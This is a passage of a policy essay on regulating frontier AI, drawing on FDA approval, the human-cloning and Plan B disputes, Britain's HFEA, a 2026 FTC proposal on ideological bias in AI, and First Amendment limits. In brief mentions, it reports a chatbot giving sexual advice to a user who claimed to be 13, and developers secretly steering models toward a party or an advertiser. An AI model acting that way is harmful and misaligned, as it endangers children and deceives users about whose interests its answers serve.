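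Finally, companies must not be able to avoid the approval process. Customs officers can stop unapproved drugs at the border. A government could similarly block a hosted model from its market, but it would struggle to stop people downloading weights published abroad. Approval at release would also not cover a company's internal use of a model. The AI Now Institute cites a 2023 proposal by Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing policy, to require authorisation before training. Officials could enforce this more easily through data centres, because large training runs need so many chips, but they would have to decide before there was a finished model to test.

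Companies might also gain too much influence over the regulator. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that company fees fund 65% of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates these fees with companies every five years and reports to them on deadlines. Congress could pay for an AI regulator from general taxes, which would make the regulator less dependent on developers but easier for Congress to underfund.

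Delay would be a more serious problem for AI than for most drugs. The FDA aims to decide on a standard new drug application within ten months of accepting it, and by then a frontier model may be obsolete. Reason magazine blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a commercial drone industry. A regulator could shorten the wait by observing tests during development, as the FDA does through an investigational new drug application, but it would need staff who understood the models.

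An approval system would also be easier to misuse politically than an emergency order. To issue a final order under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to make written findings that a court could review. Under an approval system, an official could block a model by not signing its application. Congress could treat the regulator's silence as consent after a fixed period, as drug law does with an investigational new drug application. But an understaffed AI regulator would then let dangerous models through whenever it fell behind.

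## Safety mandates and contested moral questions

The FDA cannot reject a drug on moral grounds. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lists the reasons for refusing an application, such as inadequate safety tests or a lack of evidence that the drug works, and morality is not one of them. When the agency claimed authority over human cloning, it therefore cited only safety risks. Zoon told Congress that the FDA's role was "a scientific one" and treated the social and ethical questions as separate.

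### A halt that both sides could accept

This restraint let people who disagreed about embryos support the same halt. At the House hearing where Zoon testified, Stearns (2001), in *Testimony Oversight of Human Cloning Research*, called cloning "a form of playing God." Okarma (2001), the head of Geron, which worked on embryonic stem cells, testified at the same hearing that the biotechnology industry opposed cloning babies because it was too dangerous and raised ethical and social questions. Stearns and Okarma would have disagreed about cloning an embryo for research, but the FDA's position didn't require them to settle that.

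The National Bioethics Advisory Commission found the same common ground in 1997. *Ethical Considerations*, a chapter of its cloning report, describes the physical danger as the one objection "on which almost everyone can agree." The commissioners were much less sure about the other objections. The philosopher Hans Jonas, for example, had argued that a clone would feel that an earlier twin had already lived its life. The commissioners replied that this was speculative and that genes do not fix a person's future.

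The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Recommendations of the Commission* called for a federal ban on the ground that cloning was not safe "at this time." A sunset clause would require Congress to reconsider the ban after three to five years, and the public could debate the moral questions in the meantime.

A ban based on safety lasts only as long as the danger does. According to BioCentury, Representative Tauzin pointed out that the FDA's position left open what the agency would do once it was satisfied that cloning was safe. Such a ban is inadequate for someone who believes, as The New Atlantis' *Part Five* argues, that cloning to produce children is "inherently unethical." So far, however, cloning has remained dangerous. The Shanghai researchers who announced the first monkeys cloned by the Dolly method in 2018 had transferred 79 embryos to get two healthy animals.

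A safety mandate could also block cloning forever. The Commission accepted that nobody can measure the risks to a cloned child without trying the procedure in humans. If an agency demanded proof of safety before any human trial, no one could provide it, and the agency could still claim to have no moral objection.

Relying on safety also leaves the moral question undecided. In a complaint published by ETC Group, Pat Mooney, who led an advocacy group critical of biotechnology, said the Commission had "sidestepped all the tough ethical issues." The Commission answered that time was "an ally," but Congress never reached a decision. In 2002 the President's Council on Bioethics unanimously opposed cloning to produce children but split ten to seven over how to treat cloning for research.

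Silence about embryos also helped people who accepted embryo cloning more than those who opposed it. As Baptist Press reported before the Commission published its report, private clinics would remain free to clone embryos as long as nobody used them to make babies. A scientist could regard that as a sensible compromise, but someone who thinks an embryo is a person would say the rule failed to protect the victim.

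Still, the FDA was right to stay silent. Its scientists know more than most people about miscarriage rates, but they have no special knowledge of whether an embryo is a person.

### Safe for whom?

An agency cannot measure safety until it knows whose safety counts. To assess the safety of human cloning, for example, the FDA would need to know whether a human embryo is a patient or just a cluster of cells, which better data would not settle. If embryos are patients, an experiment with as many failures as the one that produced Dolly the sheep could kill hundreds of patients to produce one child, whereas if they are just clusters of cells, most of those losses are failed laboratory work.

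The FDA's power to halt a clinical study depends on the risk to "human subjects." The women involved are clearly subjects. The Commission warned that egg donors would need hormone treatment and that the women carrying cloned embryos could have repeated miscarriages. The worst dangers, however, are to the child, who might be born with severe abnormalities. It seems obvious that cloning would harm such a child, but there is a serious argument that it would not:

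1. An act harms a person only if it leaves that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. Without cloning, this child would never have existed.
3. A life worth living is not worse for someone than never existing.
4. Cloning therefore does not harm the child, even if the child is severely disabled, as long as its life is worth living.

This is a version of the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). John Robertson, a law professor, used similar reasoning before the Commission when he argued that the first attempts at cloning could count as experiments for the child's benefit, since the child would not exist without them. Medical ethics allows more risk in an experiment that may benefit its subject.

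The Commission replied that nobody can compare existence with non-existence, and that Robertson's argument would allow a doctor to inflict any amount of suffering on a child who would otherwise not have been conceived. The second reply is overstated, because a life of constant agony may well be worse than no life at all, and premise 3 does not cover such a life. But the argument would still permit a great deal of suffering, which is enough to make it look wrong.

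Parfit rejected the conclusion. He thought parents who could have a different child without the same burdens had as strong a moral reason to do so as if the two children were the same person. On this view, the FDA could compare cloned children as a group with children conceived in other ways, such as with donated sperm. If far more of the clones were seriously ill, cloning would be the worse choice even if it made no individual child worse off.

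An infertile couple could object that a child conceived with donated sperm is not a substitute for one genetically related to them both. A clone would not really meet that wish either, since nearly all its genes would come from one person, but some couples would prefer a clone of one of them to a child with a stranger's genes. The FDA would have to take a position on what parents may reasonably want before it could tell these couples that a donor-conceived child is an equally good alternative.

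Other philosophers reject premise 1. Seana Shiffrin, for example, argued in 1999 that someone can harm a person by causing them pain or disability, even if the person would not otherwise have existed. This fits the ordinary idea that a child born with damaged lungs has suffered an injury. But it also suggests that parents who knowingly pass on a serious genetic disease harm their child, and the law allows them to conceive. The FDA could reply that it regulates the clinics that supply a technique, not the parents. That explains the limits of its authority, but not why the risk is acceptable when parents take it and unacceptable when a clinic does.

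Waiting for a better technique doesn't avoid the problem. If a doctor cloned the same adult ten years later, the child would presumably be a different person from one born today, despite having almost the same genes, just as identical twins are different people. The child born today could still complain only about mistakes that the doctor could have avoided while creating that same child.

The problem also weakens the best precedent for the FDA's claim. Javitt and Hudson cited thalidomide to show that drug law protects people not yet born. But a woman who took thalidomide was already pregnant, and without the drug the same child would probably have been born healthy. Thalidomide therefore harmed that child in the ordinary sense of premise 1, whereas a cloned child has no healthy alternative life to compare with its own.

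The FDA could avoid this argument for a while by relying only on the risks to women. The agency can stop an unreasonably dangerous trial even if every participant has consented. But if cloning became safe for women before it became safe for children, the FDA would need an answer to Robertson. It would be better for a legislature to provide one, for example by specifying in law that a study's risks include serious illness in any child born because of it.

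### Emergency contraception

Safety and widespread moral disapproval were both reasons to halt cloning, but they supported different decisions on emergency contraception. Plan B, a pill that reduces the chance of pregnancy after sex, works best within 24 hours. The FDA approved it in 1999, but only on prescription. In February 2001, 66 organisations asked the agency to let women of all ages buy it without one.

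The FDA took more than five years to reject a request to make Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, available without a prescription to women of all ages. By then, its scientific reviewers had agreed almost unanimously that women of all ages could use the drug safely without one, and an expert committee had recommended approval. In *Tummino v. Torti* (2009), Judge Korman found that the commissioner had decided against unrestricted access before the reviewers finished, at the urging of "political actors." He also cited evidence that officials worried about the morality of teenage sex. In 2006 the FDA allowed sales without a prescription to women 18 and over, apparently to help its next commissioner win Senate confirmation.

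Korman asked whether political pressure had caused the FDA to consider "factors not relevant under the controlling statute." The law allowed the agency to ask whether a teenager could use Plan B safely, but not whether she should be having sex. He vacated the refusal and told the agency to reconsider. He also ordered it to let 17-year-olds buy the drug without a prescription, because the evidence of safety was the same for them as for 18-year-olds.

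In 2011 the FDA, under a new commissioner, decided that girls of all ages could safely buy a newer one-pill version. Kathleen Sebelius, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, overruled it that December. Her stated reason was safety. About one girl in ten can become pregnant by age 11, and the manufacturer's studies did not cover the youngest girls. President Obama supported her, saying that a child should not be able to buy the pill "alongside bubble gum or batteries."

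In *Tummino v. Hamburg* (2013), Korman called this "an excuse" to make contraception harder for everyone to get. Very few 11-year-olds would use the pill, and the FDA let shops sell other drugs it had found unsafe for children, with only a warning on the label. The standards, he wrote, "are the same for aspirin and for contraceptives." He struck down the restrictions, and FDA Law Blog's *Federal Court Orders FDA to Approve OTC Emergency Contraception Without Restrictions* (2013) reports that he called the intervention "politically motivated." According to RAPS's *Judge Demolishes FDA's Plan B Appeal* (2013), he acknowledged that he could rule only on the organisations' petition and could not review the manufacturer's rejected application.

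Comparing the pill with aspirin is a good way to detect a moral objection presented as a safety concern. If an agency demands evidence about one product that it does not demand about others with similar risks, it needs to explain the difference. This kind of comparison is less useful for cloning, because no similar product exists.

The rulings have limits. Sebelius had legal authority over the FDA, and elected leaders are entitled to influence agencies. In a 2019 case about adding a citizenship question to the census, the Supreme Court held that judges should not overturn an agency's decision merely because politics influenced it, but it rejected the question because the government's stated reason was contrived. A court today would probably pay less attention than Korman did to White House pressure and more to whether the safety explanation was believable.

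The same reasoning would apply to cloning if it ever became safe. Officials who blocked it on moral grounds would be doing what Korman forbade, although many people who welcomed his rulings would want cloning to stay illegal.

### A regulator with moral instructions

Britain gave its fertility regulator moral instructions. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. The committee's 1984 report recommended a licensing authority and a 14-day limit on embryo research. The members accepted that an embryo develops gradually and that biology alone did not require a limit of 14 days, but they thought the law needed a clear line. Three members opposed all research on embryos.

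Parliament debated these proposals for years. In April 1990, the House of Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow embryo research, with the parties letting members vote according to their consciences. The resulting Act created the HFEA and set some of the moral limits it had to follow. The Act also barred doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the authority, because the HFEA's decisions were not only medical.

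The Act required a clinic, before treating a woman, to consider the welfare of any child who might be born as a result. Parliament had therefore decided that a future child's interests count, so a clinic could consider them without first solving the non-identity problem. The clinic also had to consider the child's "need" for a father. Many people thought this was unfair to single women and lesbian couples, and in 2008 Parliament replaced it with a need for "supportive parenting." An American safety agency could not openly consider either question, though Korman's rulings suggest that it might do so secretly.

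Parliament left some moral questions to Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA. In 2005 the Law Lords ruled that the HFEA could license tests to find an embryo whose tissue matched that of a sick sibling. The HFEA's governing Act did not mention these tests, but the judges held that Parliament had intended the regulator to make such ethical choices within the Act's limits.

The British system is more open about what the regulator is doing, and the regulator keeps its authority when a technique becomes safe. But the system gives appointed officials considerable power over moral questions. That is easier to accept when a legislature has debated the subject at length and can quickly overrule them. The FDA was in a weaker position with cloning because Congress had given it no moral instructions and could not agree on any.

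### Agreement without a shared morality

The political philosopher John Rawls offered a reason why officials might limit themselves to safety. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that people who use political power over basic matters should justify it with reasons that citizens of different faiths and philosophies could reasonably accept, an idea he called public reason. A risk of miscarriage meets this standard because an atheist and a Catholic can both understand why it matters, whereas the claim that cloning offends God depends on a belief that many citizens reasonably reject.

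In a 1995 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. He called these "incompletely theorized agreements." One person may want to save an endangered bird because God made it, and another because it eats insects that damage crops. Both can support the same law without resolving their deeper disagreement.

The cloning halt fits both ideas. The FDA gave a public reason, while Stearns and Okarma had partly different reasons for supporting the same outcome. But Sunstein's kind of agreement is fragile if it depends on facts that may change. If a safe method of cloning appeared, Stearns would still be opposed and Okarma might not be, and the disagreement the halt had postponed would return.

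Critics object that safety is not neutral either, because every threshold for acceptable risk contains a value judgement. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure we need to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose an agency must allow or block a product that has a probability *p* of being dangerous. Let *L* be the loss if it allows a dangerous product and *D* the loss if it blocks a safe one. Blocking has the lower expected loss when:

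*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, which means *p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*)

If allowing a dangerous product would be nine times as bad as blocking a safe one, the agency should block the product when *p*, the probability that it is dangerous, is above 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Experiments can help estimate *p*, but they cannot determine how much a child's health matters compared with a couple's wish for a baby.

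The critics are right about this, but safety rules can still serve a purpose. An agency can be neutral in a more modest sense if it applies the same values to every product. Nearly everyone agrees that death and illness are bad, though people disagree about how much risk is worth taking and about whether contraception is bad. An agency can therefore give illness a weight that the legislature chose or left it to choose, as long as it does not secretly penalize products that its officials dislike.

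### The FTC's statement on accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed policing ideological bias in AI in a way that tests these limits. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) relies on the law against deception, not the unfairness test. The FTC (2026) said companies could be deceiving consumers if they distorted a model's answers for "undisclosed ideological objectives." It also announced that both of its two commissioners had voted to seek comments.

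Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the theory. Companies tell consumers, directly or by implication, that their models are meant to give accurate answers, so a company misleads consumers if it secretly trains a model to put an ideological goal first. Ordinary mistakes are not deceptive under this theory, and a company can avoid liability by disclosing the goal prominently. The FTC's example is a model whose developer has trained it to correct supposed "historical injustices" when answering factual questions.

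Moriarty (2026) points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the legal theory covers claims made about a model, not the content of its output. A company could sell a strongly left-wing or right-wing chatbot if it was open about doing so. This is the best defence of the proposal, since consumer law has long required companies to describe their products truthfully.

However, the FTC would often have to decide which answers were accurate before it could prove that a company had lied. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) compare the proposal with a 2004 petition asking the FTC to investigate Fox News for calling itself "Fair and Balanced." The FTC's chairman declined because he could not judge the slogan without judging the news. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that correcting a supposed bias in private speech is "no job for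 government."

Szóka and colleagues are right that the FTC cannot police vague claims of accuracy without policing accuracy itself, but they wrongly extend this conclusion to every claim of accuracy. If a developer advertised that it gave its chatbot no instructions about political parties, but had secretly instructed it to favour one, the FTC could compare the advertisement with the instructions without deciding which party deserves support. Szóka and colleagues accept that the FTC could act against a chatbot that recommends products because of a hidden payment.

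Groups with quite different politics opposed the proposal. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026) accuses the FTC of trying to become the "Federal Truth Commission." The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the idea that removing bias from an AI system makes it less accurate. For example, a lender's model may wrongly treat reliable borrowers from one neighbourhood as risky, and correcting that error would make its predictions more accurate.

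Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation make the fullest objection in their *Comments* (2026). They argue that there is no neutral version of a model for a developer to distort. A model fresh from pre-training answers questions poorly, and people have to decide which answers to reward before it becomes useful. The groups also argue that the proposal itself is not neutral, because it warns about "so-called 'equity'" and gives no matching example from the political right. A later Commission could use the same theory against models whose answers about vaccines or climate change it disliked.

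The proposal is also hard to reconcile with FTC chairman Ferguson's earlier views. Moriarty recalls that Ferguson opposed an FTC complaint about Snapchat's chatbot, saying the complaint conflicted with the First Amendment. The complaint is not public, but at about the same time, several states accused the company of calling the chatbot safe for children when it had given sexual advice to a user who claimed to be 13. Harm to a child is a much more ordinary reason for a consumer-protection case than a biased answer about history.

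According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC would probably answer that misleading commercial claims have no First Amendment protection. That answer would work for the false advertisement about party instructions. It would not work if the challenged claim was only that the chatbot tries to be accurate, and the only evidence against that claim was that the FTC disagreed with the chatbot's answers.

The three groups suggest requiring factual disclosures instead. A developer could publish a model's system prompt, the instructions it receives before a user types anything. In a study they cite, 89% of participants supported some disclosure of this kind. The prompt already exists, so the developer would not have to describe its own beliefs. But the prompt would reveal only some of the model's biases, since training also shapes its answers.

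### Speech and approval before release

The three groups' argument could also apply to safety rules. If the choices developers make in training are a form of expression, a law requiring approval before release might resemble a law requiring approval before publication. Courts call approval before publication a prior restraint and rarely allow it. The groups also argue that selling a model as a product does not remove its protection, because books and films are products too.

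In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required cinemas to submit films to a state board before showing them. The Court held that a board could review films in advance only if it had the burden of proving that a film was unprotected by the First Amendment, and if it quickly either issued a licence or went to court for a prompt ruling. If these rules applied to frontier models, a regulator could not block a release just by failing to answer. The rules would also be hard to reconcile with drug-style approval, in which the manufacturer has to prove that its product is safe.

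Informal pressure can also be unconstitutional. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Court ruled against the Rhode Island Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable. The commission could not ban a book, but it mentioned possible prosecution in its letters, and at least one distributor stopped selling the listed titles. A government that threatened an AI company over its model's political answers would face the same objection, even if the company had agreed to a "voluntary" review.

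A rule about what an agent does is much easier to defend than a rule about what a model says. Breaking into a hospital's computers is not protected speech, even though an agent does it by writing code. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about burning draft cards, the government may restrict conduct that includes some expression if it has an important reason unrelated to the message and restricts no more expression than necessary. Requiring a secure sandbox would probably pass this test. Requiring a model to refuse questions about poisons is less certain to pass, because that rule depends on what the model tells people.

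### Four drafting rules

A legislature that wanted an agency to control dangerous technology without judging its morality could write four rules into the statute:

1. The agency may act only against listed physical or financial harms, and the statute says whose harms count.
2. The threshold for action does not depend on a product's viewpoint, and it is the same for products with similar risks.
3. The agency publishes its reasons and evidence, with any necessary redactions, and a court can review them promptly.
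4. The agency may not restrict a product on moral grounds unless the legislature has written the moral limit into the statute.

The first two rules would exclude most of the FTC's theory about ideology, because reading a slanted answer about history is not a physical or financial injury. Losing money because a chatbot secretly favoured an advertiser is a financial injury, as is being refused a loan because of a biased prediction. But a list of harms can easily be too short. One that covered only physical injury might leave out severe depression, so the legislature would have to decide whether to include mental illness.

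The list would also require the legislature to decide whose harm counts. For cloning, Congress could have listed illness in a future child without deciding whether an embryo is a person. It would still have needed to choose a baseline, such as the rate of serious illness among children conceived by IVF. That choice involves a moral judgement, but legislators would have made it openly and could change it.

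The third rule responds to a concern the Cato Institute has about the government's recent treatment of AI companies. Cato warns that officials who don't have to explain their decisions or meet any fixed threshold could punish a company for a model they consider "too woke." Cato goes too far in claiming that the company then cannot go to court, since Anthropic won its case against the Defense Department. But Anthropic had strong evidence of retaliation, and a company that receives an unexplained order may have none.

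Published reasons would not have been enough in the Plan B cases, because the FDA and Sebelius both gave reasons that sounded like concerns about safety. Korman saw through the FDA's reasons partly because the plaintiffs had obtained internal records and questioned officials under oath. He saw through Sebelius's by looking at how the FDA treated other drugs. A court therefore needs the power to examine an agency's records when there is good evidence of a hidden motive, and the agency should have to explain why it treated similar products differently.

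The fourth rule has the most serious drawback because a legislature may never decide. Under this rule, the FDA would have to allow human cloning once it was safe, even if most Americans still opposed it and Congress was still arguing about embryos. Britain shows that a regulator does not need the rule if the legislature is willing to give it moral instructions. If the legislature is unwilling, the choice is to let a safe but disputed technology go ahead or let officials invent safety reasons to stop it.

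A statute could make that choice less abrupt. The Commission wanted an expert body to report on cloning before its proposed ban expired. Congress could similarly require an agency to give it a year's notice before lifting a safety halt. Legislators who wanted a permanent ban would have that year to pass one, and if they failed, the technology would become legal.
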